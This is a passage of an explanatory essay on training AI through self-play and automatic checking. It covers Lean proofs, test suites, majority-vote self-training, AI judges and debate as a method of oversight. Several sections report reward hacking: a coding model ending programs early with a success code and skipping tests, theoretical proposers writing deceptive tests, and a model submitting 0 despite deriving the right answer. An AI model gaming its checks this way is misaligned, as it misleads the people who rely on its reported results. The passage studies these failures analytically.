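- Could a kernel bug be responsible? Several independent kernels checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes.

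The Lean community announced "full confidence" in the result, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). People had to agree on a short statement, and software checked everything else.

A lot can depend on reading the statement closely, as a result from the previous month shows. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles that ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short logical conditions, and it held that the time needed to solve them must grow exponentially with their size. The model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly.

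Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean statement expresses the intended result correctly, though with a weaker bound than the accompanying paper gives. Szeider also calculated that the best version of the new algorithm differs from trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. The theorem is important for the theory of computation, but the algorithm won't speed up any real calculation. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't reveal this limitation, because the statement is about what happens as puzzles grow without limit.

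Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how it trained these models, so neither proof can be credited to self-play. People also took part in the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided it from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The two results still show that people can now safely accept a conclusion without having followed the reasoning behind it, provided that they can state the conclusion in Lean.

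### What a test leaves out

Most software has no proof, so developers run it on chosen inputs and compare the output with what they expect. Suppose someone asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the model writes

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function counts any year divisible by four as a leap year. This is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, including 2000, 2023 and 2024. But it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

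In each 400-year cycle the function makes three mistakes. If a program is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ independent random tests is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 3/400$ and 100 tests, the faulty function passes all of them about 47% of the time. A Lean proof that the function matches the calendar rule would have to cover every year, so any attempt to prove it would fail.

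The formula also assumes that nobody wrote the program with those tests in mind. Training breaks this assumption because it reinforces any program that passes. A function that answers yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for all other years also passes the first three tests, though it is wrong for nearly one year in four. A model that can see the tests may find this sort of program before it finds a correct one.

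### One model that breaks code and repairs it

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses tests as the checker in a proposer-solver game. The model receives real software projects, but no bug descriptions or instructions for running the tests.

1. As the proposer, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks the code, usually by deleting parts of several files.
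2. It then removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the damage. Those original tests define the bug, because a repair has to make them pass again.
3. A series of automatic checks rejects faulty tasks. The tests must pass before the damage and some must fail after it. Each damaged file must also matter, so restoring that file alone has to fix at least one failing test.
4. As the solver, the same model receives the damaged project and the missing tests, and tries to repair the code. It earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. Failed repairs can become new bugs for one further round.

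If a share $s$ of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the task fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.55 for a bug that the solver fixes in two of eight attempts and about −0.58 for one it fixes in seven of eight.

Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English. The model had not seen such descriptions during self-play, so its skill transferred at least to this new format.

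When the instructions simply asked for bugs, the proposer made trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less. The proposer did best when it sometimes undid past changes from the project's history. Rewarding it according to the solver's success rate made almost no difference, much as in Absolute Zero. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than producing new ones. The method doesn't need people to set each task, but people wrote the projects and their tests.

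### Gaming the tests

Wei and colleagues took two precautions against cheating. They restored the original test files before marking a repair, so the solver gained nothing by editing them. They also deleted the project's history, where the solver could have looked up the undamaged code. A user had reported similar loopholes in SWE-bench in 2025.

METR and *EvilGenie* recorded such cheating in finished models, and in March 2025 OpenAI researchers described it in a coding model during training. That model learned to end a program with a success code before all the tests had run, and to make the testing software skip tests. Developers can close each loophole once they see it, but every new software project may bring others. A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere, a risk discussed under premise 5.

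The proposer can also cheat, because in Self-play SWE-RL it writes both the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results. Wei and colleagues point out that it could write a test that passes at random about one time in five, close to the success rate that earns it the highest reward. The solver could not learn anything from such a test, since no repair would change the odds. Banning random tests would not be enough, because a test can calculate a random-looking result from the text of the solver's code. Even with fixed tests, the proposer could hide a random failure in the project and scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it.

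Wei and colleagues present these as theoretical strategies and do not report that their model used them. They advise basing tasks on varied real code and keeping the proposer from straying far from its instructions. This is nearly the opposite of the approach in Go, where developers want the players to exploit the rules as fully as they can. When the model helps to write the tests, premise 3 may hold only if training stops well before the model exploits them that fully.

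### The gap between the specification and the aim

A specification is the exact condition that a checker tests, such as a Lean statement or a set of expected outputs. If $S$ is the set of results that meet the specification and $W$ is the set that people want, the specification gap is

$$S \setminus W$$

which is everything that passes but that nobody wanted. A checker can be flawless and still leave a large gap. Training rewards anything in $S$, so it will tend to settle in the gap if the easiest results to produce are there.

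Mistranslated theorems are one example. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that $(a - b) + b = a$ therefore fails when $b$ is larger than $a$, although a translator might easily write it that way. Other errors make a hard problem trivial. If the translated problem is about a natural number below zero, Lean will accept a proof of anything about it, because no such number exists. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 automatically translated problems and kept 3,323 after another model removed those it judged impossible to prove because of translation errors. This filter could have missed problems that translation errors made too easy.

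DeepMind met a related difficulty when its AI attempted problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), reviewers graded 200 of the AI's solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* presents complete Lean proofs as the remedy. Lean would reject every faulty argument, but it would still accept a correct answer to a misread question.

A specification can be correct but cover too little. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. The theorem applies only to data smaller than one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the program by running it more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's Lean code, but it found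 that a tiny file with a false, enormous stated size could crash the part that opens archives, which had no proof. It also found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

A program can also meet its specification on every input and still be unwanted. The lean-zip theorem, taken alone, would hold for a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged and saved no space. Similarly, a Python function that alphabetizes a hospital's patient list could also post the list on a public website and still pass every test of the list it returns. Someone could add a rule against sending data anywhere, but only after thinking of the danger.

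### Stronger guarantees cover less work

The checkers can be put in a rough order, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Checker | What a pass guarantees | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, with a statement from a trusted library | The theorem is true, barring a bug shared by all the kernels | Mathematics that people have already stated formally |
| Lean, with a newly written statement | The theorem or program meets that statement, which may be the wrong one | More mathematics, and software whose behaviour someone can define exactly |
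| An interpreter running one program on one input | The output is right for that input | Mainly exercises, such as those in Absolute Zero |
| Tests written by people | The program works on the tested inputs, unless it games them | Much everyday software |
| Tests chosen or run by the model | The same, if the tests themselves are honest | Potentially any software that runs |

Premise 3 is strongest in the first row, where a model has almost nothing to exploit. Most paid work, including management, teaching and medicine, does not appear in the table.

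AI can put some work into a form that proof software can check. *LeanMarathon* turned seven theorems from two research papers into about 27,000 lines of checked Lean, and the agents behind lean-zip replaced many possible tests with a proof. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the statements being proved. A model can draft those too, but Lean cannot check whether a draft matches what its users meant.

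## Answers checked by the model itself

There is no proof checker or test suite for a summary, a business plan or a diagnosis, so a system that trains on such work without people has to score its own answers. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, so a model may be able to grade answers to questions it could not answer itself. When a model checks better than it answers, it can learn from its own scores.

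### When checking is easier than answering

Someone who cannot remember the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list. Language models often show the same difference, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define it for a model's own answers as its accuracy in checking them minus its accuracy in producing them. If the model answers a share $U_G$ of questions correctly, accepts a share $a$ of its correct answers and rejects a share $b$ of its wrong ones, the gap is

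$$\Delta = \left[\,U_G\,a + (1 - U_G)\,b\,\right] - U_G$$

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then right 74% of the time, so the gap between its accuracy at checking and at answering is 34 points. If training keeps only the answers that the model accepts, 64% of them are correct instead of 40%.

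Part of this gap is useless for training, though. A model that rejected everything would judge 60% of its answers correctly and have a gap of 20 points, but it would have no accepted answers to learn from. When Davidson and colleagues measure how well models check answers proposed by users, they subtract the score a model would get by always giving the more likely verdict. Doing the same here would leave 14 points.

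They also taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. At first the models could neither recognise nor state the facts. After some exposure, they could recognise facts that they could not yet state. This gap usually closed once they could do both. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state a fact faster than the ability to recognise it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on public records from 2002 to 2024. The two models could state and recognise recent share prices, but never became good at both for winning lottery numbers, which few people write about.

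Models can also be unreliable at recognizing correct answers. When the researchers changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model trained this way would reward itself for either answer, even though the two contradict each other.

Memory for facts is only one source of the gap between checking an answer and producing one. Many problems in mathematics and programming are easier to check than to solve, much as a finished sudoku grid can be checked in a minute but may take an hour to fill in. Taste may be another source, since models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. But the size of that gap is hard to estimate, because nobody has an objective measure of how often such preferences are right.

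### A majority vote as an answer key

A common way to reward a model without an answer key is to measure agreement among its own answers, without asking for a verdict on whether they are correct.

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and counts them.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the answer key.
4. Each attempt that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
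5. The update makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

Taking a vote among a model's answers works well when its mistakes differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six different wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win the vote.

Now suppose that the mistakes agree, so that the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With nine attempts, the wrong answer wins if it comes up at least five times, which has a probability of

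$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73$$

In a typical round, six attempts give the wrong answer and three give the right one. Under the usual comparison with the group's average, each wrong attempt receives a credit of +0.71 and each right one −1.41, so training on this question tends to make the wrong answer more common. Once the wrong answer's share reaches 70%, it wins the vote 90% of the time, and at 80% it wins 98% of the time.

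With enough attempts, the most common answer wins every time, and the process is easy to follow exactly. Training methods often balance the reward against a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the current model. If $p_t$ is the share of the most common answer after $t$ rounds, the best policy for the next round satisfies

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1 - p_{t+1}} = e^{1/\lambda}\, \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

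Each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the share approaches 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. If the factor is 2, the wrong answer in the example rises from 60% to 75% in the first round, 86% in the second and 92% in the third.

A model that follows any fixed rule assigning one answer to each question agrees with itself perfectly and earns the highest possible reward, even if the rule is absurd. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) formally analyses how models collapse into consistent but wrong answers. It gives an extreme case in which a model answers 0 to every mathematics problem and so always agrees with its own majority vote. A model that starts out fairly good may drift towards the correct rule for a while, but the reward does not keep it there.

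### From improvement to collapse

Majority votes can nevertheless work about as well as true answers for a time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training on majority votes raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, from 63.6% to 67.8%. A common training method that uses true answers reached 67.4%.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues followed such training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first, their models improved about as fast as models trained on correct answers. Later, accuracy suddenly collapsed while the reward stayed high, because the models had learned to give the same answer to every problem.

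In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained a general-purpose 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, using majority votes among its own answers as the reward. Its performance improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. In one response from step 846, the model derived the correct answer but submitted 0. By then, submitting 0 secured agreement with its other attempts, and submitting the correct answer would have risked that agreement. The reward had taught the model not to report a solution it could still find.

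In tests by Rahman and colleagues, majority votes improved only the models with extra mathematical training. They also tried a reward for confidence called self-certainty, which is high when a model strongly favours a few possible next words over the rest. A model can raise this score by becoming surer of everything it writes. Accuracy collapsed in every setting where they used this reward.

Earlier training made a large difference to how well models learned from majority votes. Llama models with 3 billion parameters learned from the votes after first being trained on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and they learned more if they had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with solutions but no reasoning did not help. The researchers had kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer, so this earlier training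 gives the model true labels before it begins to score itself.

The R-Zero system combines majority voting with a proposer that writes mathematics questions. The solver's most common answer to each question becomes the answer key. The proposer receives the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts agree with that key. This level of agreement is a sign that the question has the right difficulty, but also that the vote is unreliable. *R-Zero* (2025) reports that the solver improved over three rounds even though the key's accuracy, judged against answers from GPT-4o, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

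*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how R-Zero affected an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's other abilities. The model's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 7.2% to 13.3%, but its score on a strict test of following instructions fell from 43.1% to 37.6%. With a Llama model of the same size, R-Zero lowered the scores for mathematics, conversation and following instructions.

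### Logic puzzles with and without an answer key

Measuring how much a model loses by checking its own work requires tasks that have true answers which can be withheld. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, A says "B is a knave", and B says "We are both knights". If B were a knight, A would be one too, but then A's statement would be true and B would be a knave. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

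The researchers, most of them at Google, gave a Gemma model the puzzles without solutions. The model wrote several answers to each puzzle, then judged each answer several times. The researchers labelled an answer correct or incorrect if enough of these verdicts agreed, and dropped it otherwise. Training then raised the probability of answers labelled correct relative to those labelled incorrect. In a more elaborate version, the model also revised the answers it had rejected and trained on pairs of a rejected answer and a revision it had accepted. A parallel set of runs based the labels on the true solutions instead.

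| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on puzzles with 2–8 people |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7% |
| One round, own verdicts with revision | 42.2% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles, then harder ones, own verdicts | 44.8% |
| One round, true labels | 46.6% |
| Easy puzzles, then harder ones, true labels | 53.3% |

The fairest comparisons are between runs of the same kind. The model's own verdicts gave about 62% of the improvement that true labels gave, both in one round and over two stages. The remaining difference was largest in relative terms on puzzles with six to eight people, where the two-stage run reached 20.6% with the model's own verdicts and 28.2% with true labels.

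The timing of the true labels mattered too. When the model used its own verdicts for the easy puzzles and true labels for the harder ones, it also reached 53.3%. When it used true labels first and its own verdicts afterwards, it reached only 48.0%. A model may therefore need true labels mainly for problems near the edge of its ability, which are also the hardest for people to label.

Model size changed the result considerably. The 1-billion-parameter model was a poor checker and gained almost nothing, going from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, compared with 12.5% with true labels. The 12-billion-parameter model went from 47.5% to 52.8% by revising its own answers, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of the performance with true labels. It is about 87% of the improvement, which is still a much larger share than in the smaller models. They did not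 test whether the remaining gap closes in larger models or report a two-stage run for the 12-billion-parameter model.

Two further results suggest caution. Training on the model's own verdicts made its first answer more accurate, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed. The model mostly became better at choosing among solutions it could already find. The gains also shrank when the researchers moved from the puzzles to a broad collection of mathematics and science questions, including some without checkable answers. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500.

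### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers an explanation for why majority votes work as well as they do. A training step combines many questions and changes one shared set of parameters, whereas the 60–40 example above treats each question in isolation. Wilson, Huang and Huang found that less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch.

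Each question pushes the parameters in some direction. Pushes towards careful reasoning are similar on many questions, so they add up. A push towards the wrong answer 17 on one question has little in common with a push towards the wrong answer 40 on another, so these largely cancel out. Let $B$ be the number of questions in a batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong majority. Let $\rho_g$ be the average similarity between the pushes under true labels, and $\rho_e$ the average similarity between the errors. If the pushes and the errors are of equal size, the part of the update that points in an irrelevant direction, relative to the size of the correct update, is

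$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\, \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}}$$

With 30% of the votes wrong and $\rho_g = 0.02$, the formula gives:

| | 256 questions | 25,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Related errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A larger batch removes almost all the harm from unrelated errors but very little of the harm from related ones.

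The measurements fit this account. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity between pushes under true labels was about 0.02 on questions with a correct majority. The similarity between voting errors was about 0.0004, no more than random rewards would produce. Across five models, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In the first batch, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority.

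Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted true labels and measured the cosine between the corrupted update and the correct one, where 1 means that both point the same way. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. At about 30% under that rule, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the right answers. A confidence reward and a learned reward model also gave cosines measurably below 1, because they favour a certain kind of response on every question.

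Their explanation has three conditions:

- The model's mistakes must be unrelated from one question to the next.
- Each batch must be large and varied, with well over 50 questions in the case of the main model.
- The votes must come from the current model. Votes from the model as it was before training were almost as accurate but delivered far less of the correct update.

The first condition can fail when a model has a misconception that affects many questions. It also fails once a model starts to fall back on a single answer, such as 0, because the model is then biased towards that same answer on every question. This may be how improvement turns into the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw.

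Wilson and colleagues analysed their runs only up to step 20, whereas the collapse on science questions came after step 500. Over the nine consecutive steps they examined, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training on true labels also produced a better model. At the start, the most common of 64 answers was correct on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with training on votes and 84.5% with training on true labels. They trained only a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with meaningless rewards, so any gain is harder to credit to the votes.

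### Judging open-ended work

Voting works only if a program can compare the answers. Two good summaries of the same article may have almost no sentences in common, so researchers have looked for other ways to score open-ended work.

*J-Zero* trains a judge along with the proposer and solver. A judge trained on its own preferences could reinforce its biases, so it trains instead on pairs of answers whose ranking does not depend on its opinion. In some pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In others, the proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct attempt. Iterated amplification is based on the same idea, but here a model does the splitting.

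These rules are only sometimes right. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, it agreed that the solver's answer was better in 87.9% of cases in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, but in more than 50% by the fourth round and 70% to 80% later, as the solver became better at the parts. So most of the labels in one half of the judge's training data were probably wrong for the first three rounds.

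The judge also brings in outside evidence. Despite the words "zero data" in the paper's title, it starts as an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on a large set of preferences curated by people and AI. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter solver on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8. When the judge was frozen at its starting point, the score reached 16.4, so the existing judge alone accounted for about 60% of the improvement. AI judges score these benchmarks, and the researchers used benchmark scores to choose which version of each model to report. The results show that training the judge helps, but not whether people would prefer the answers by a similar margin.

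*G-Zero* has no judge. Its proposer writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$. The solver first gives an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes when the hint is present:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t}) \right]$$

Suppose someone asks why their bread did not rise, and the solver blames old yeast. The hint that very hot water kills yeast would make that answer less likely, so $\delta$ would be large. The proposer earns a reward for hints with a large $\delta$, and the solver learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint over the one it gave without the hint.

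This loop uses no outside evidence about quality. A false hint would also change the answer, and $\delta$ does not distinguish corrections from mistakes. Huang and colleagues prove a mathematical guarantee for a simplified version, but it assumes that answers with hints are usually better. To limit the damage from bad hints, they train the solver only on the half of the pairs with the smaller shifts, since hints that cause large shifts may reveal an answer.

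They did measure success with external checks, using competition problems with known answers, a program that tests whether a reply follows instructions, and a large Qwen model that judges conversations. After two rounds, the average score rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for a Qwen model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for a Llama model. The Llama model's conversation score rose by 3.7 points, but the Qwen model's fell by half a point. With gains this small, it is unclear how much the models learned from the hints.

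*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, which turns open-ended work into a guessing game. Several copies of a model summarise the same document, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with important passages masked. All the copies then read each other's summaries and vote on which of them is the spy. Because the program assigned the role, it can check each vote exactly and reward the correct ones.

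The writers' reward depends on how many votes they attract. If $m_u$ is the number of votes against the spy and $\bar{m}_c$ the average number against the others, the spy receives $-\beta(m_u - \bar{m}_c)$. Each of the other writers, who number $|C|$, receives

$$r_j = \frac{\beta}{|C|}(m_u - \bar{m}_c) - \lambda(m_j - \bar{m}_c)$$

where $m_j$ is the number of votes against that writer, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Take five players and set both constants to 1. If the spy gets three votes and one other writer gets two, the spy receives −2.5, the suspected writer −0.875, and the remaining three 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so the writers compete to look well informed.

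The independent evidence in SpyRL is the document and the record of who saw all of it. This evidence settles a narrower question than whether a summary is good. A summary that leaves out the key figure may give the spy away, but clumsy prose probably will not, because every player is a copy of the same model and writes about equally well. A writer might also avoid suspicion by packing in details that only a reader of the full text could know, though most people don't want that in a summary. The program can check the guesses, but the writers' rewards still come from the opinions of other copies.

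Wang and colleagues measured how often SpyRL's output won in comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it won 75.4% of comparisons for summaries and 77.3% for creative writing. Summaries and stories that attracted more votes also tended to be worse, so the game seems to track quality to some extent. On seven mathematics benchmarks, which are scored against known answers, the same model improved by about 6%.

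*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) comes closest to handing over the checking of difficult work. DeepSeek wanted a model that writes proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Human experts first marked a set of AI-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for fatally flawed. A verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its mark. If it predicted $s'$ and the expert gave $s$, it earned

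$$1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right mark while inventing errors to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker, again starting from expert marks, to judge whether the reported errors were real. The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier and also had to assess its own proofs. It earned more for reporting a flaw than for falsely claiming that a proof was correct.

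As the proofs improved, experts found their errors harder to spot, and the system gradually took over the labelling. It ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the second checker to test every reported error. If the checker confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it confirmed no errors, the proof received full marks. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with those of experts in spot checks.

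The outside evidence thus came mainly at the beginning, when experts set the standard that the verifier later applied to harder proofs. The verifier's later labels could still be wrong if every run missed the same error. But the measure of final success did not depend on those labels, because people had set the test problems and human experts could still mark the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90.

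## The theory of training by debate

A verifier trained to match experts' marks gets no reward for finding an error the experts missed. In debate, an opponent looks for errors and wins by finding them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other, with a person as the judge. Self-play would then be a method of oversight as well as training, because the debate is meant to help the judge reward correct answers to questions the judge could not answer alone.

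### The rules of the game

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee applies as it does in Go. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer.

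Suppose Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices and weather, but the debate covers only the point that decides the answer. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has given up her own answer.

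The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the best strategy is to give the right answer and defend it. During training, a second model that imitates human judges can score most of the debates. After training, the debating model can answer questions without a debate.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end.

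### What a limited judge can verify

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the length $n$ of the question. The theory of debate assumes that the judge can only work in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

| Who helps the judge | What the judge can decide | Class |
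|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions that the judge can answer directly | P |
| One adviser, who offers a solution | Questions where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check, such as whether a route under 1,000 km visits 50 towns | NP |
| Two opponents, who may make polynomially many statements | Questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took, such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves | PSPACE |

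The last row follows from the way the statements alternate. If $H$ is the judge's verdict on question $q$ after statements $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots \; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Every problem in PSPACE can be stated in this form.

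A single adviser can do better than the table suggests. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that one adviser can also convince a judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE if the judge asks random questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that such results fail when the answer depends on a "black box", something the judge can consult but not write down as a formula. Human judgement is such a black box, which is a reason to have an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-adviser methods to some computations that consult a black box, so the opponent may not always be necessary.

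### One disputed branch out of a million

An example adapted from Irving and colleagues shows how a short debate can test a very large claim. Alice says there are 82,026 prime numbers below $2^{20}$ (1,048,576), which is one more than the true count. Her total depends on about a million smaller claims, each about whether one number is prime. The judge can test any one number but doesn't have time to test them all.

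1. Alice splits her total into 43,390 primes in the lower half of the range and 38,636 in the upper half. The judge checks that the two add up.
2. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong. Bob challenges the upper half.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again challenges the wrong part.

After 20 rounds one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test. Testing a single number at random would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. If Alice had given the true total, she could have answered every challenge correctly and Bob would have lost.

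*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. If there are $s$ steps, the judge needs $\log_2 s$ bits to learn which step Bob means, plus three bits for its result and its two inputs. For a computation of a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits.

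They prove that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ for any problem that debate can efficiently decide. If the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge must read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 20 for a question of a million bits. The real number may be several times higher. For instance, when checking the debate takes $n^3$ steps, their upper bound is about 63. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and reading a bit is a much smaller task than judging a disputed point in medicine or law.

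### What the proofs assume

The 2018 theorem shows that the honest side has a winning strategy, but training still has to find it. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small game in which learning fails. In every round, Alice answers the same yes-or-no question using one of two arguments, and Bob replies. The first argument leads the judge to the right verdict whatever Bob says. If Alice uses the second, the judge adopts Bob's answer. Neither debater knows which argument is which. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob then agrees with her, she wins, so she has no reason to change and gives the wrong answer in every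 later round.

In the usual analysis, this strategy is acceptable because nothing Bob does can improve his worst case, which is losing every round to a perfect opponent. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided. Bob then does best by always contradicting Alice, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In another of their examples, debaters who follow this improved objective can still get half the answers wrong, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. These are worst cases in invented games, so they are weak evidence about real training, but they show that debaters can fail to learn honest play even when it is the best strategy.

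The judge also has to be right about the final small step. In the prime-counting debate, Bob chooses the branch, so he can lead an honest Alice to any of the million numbers. If the judge is wrong about just one of them and Bob knows which, Bob can get the judge to reject her correct count every time, even though the judge is right about 99.9999% of the numbers.

People make predictable mistakes, such as accepting a bad argument for something they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, choosing better ones or taking a majority vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues finds that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury may reduce the risk.

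The judge's errors can also do disproportionate harm during learning. Suppose the best learner would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, and the real judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Lechner and colleagues show that in debate it can grow in proportion to $k \times d$, even when the debaters cooperate.

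Finally, Bob must be able to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Using two copies of the same model prevents Alice from being much cleverer than Bob, but Bob may still fail if the flaw is too hard for either of them to find.

### Errors that neither side can find

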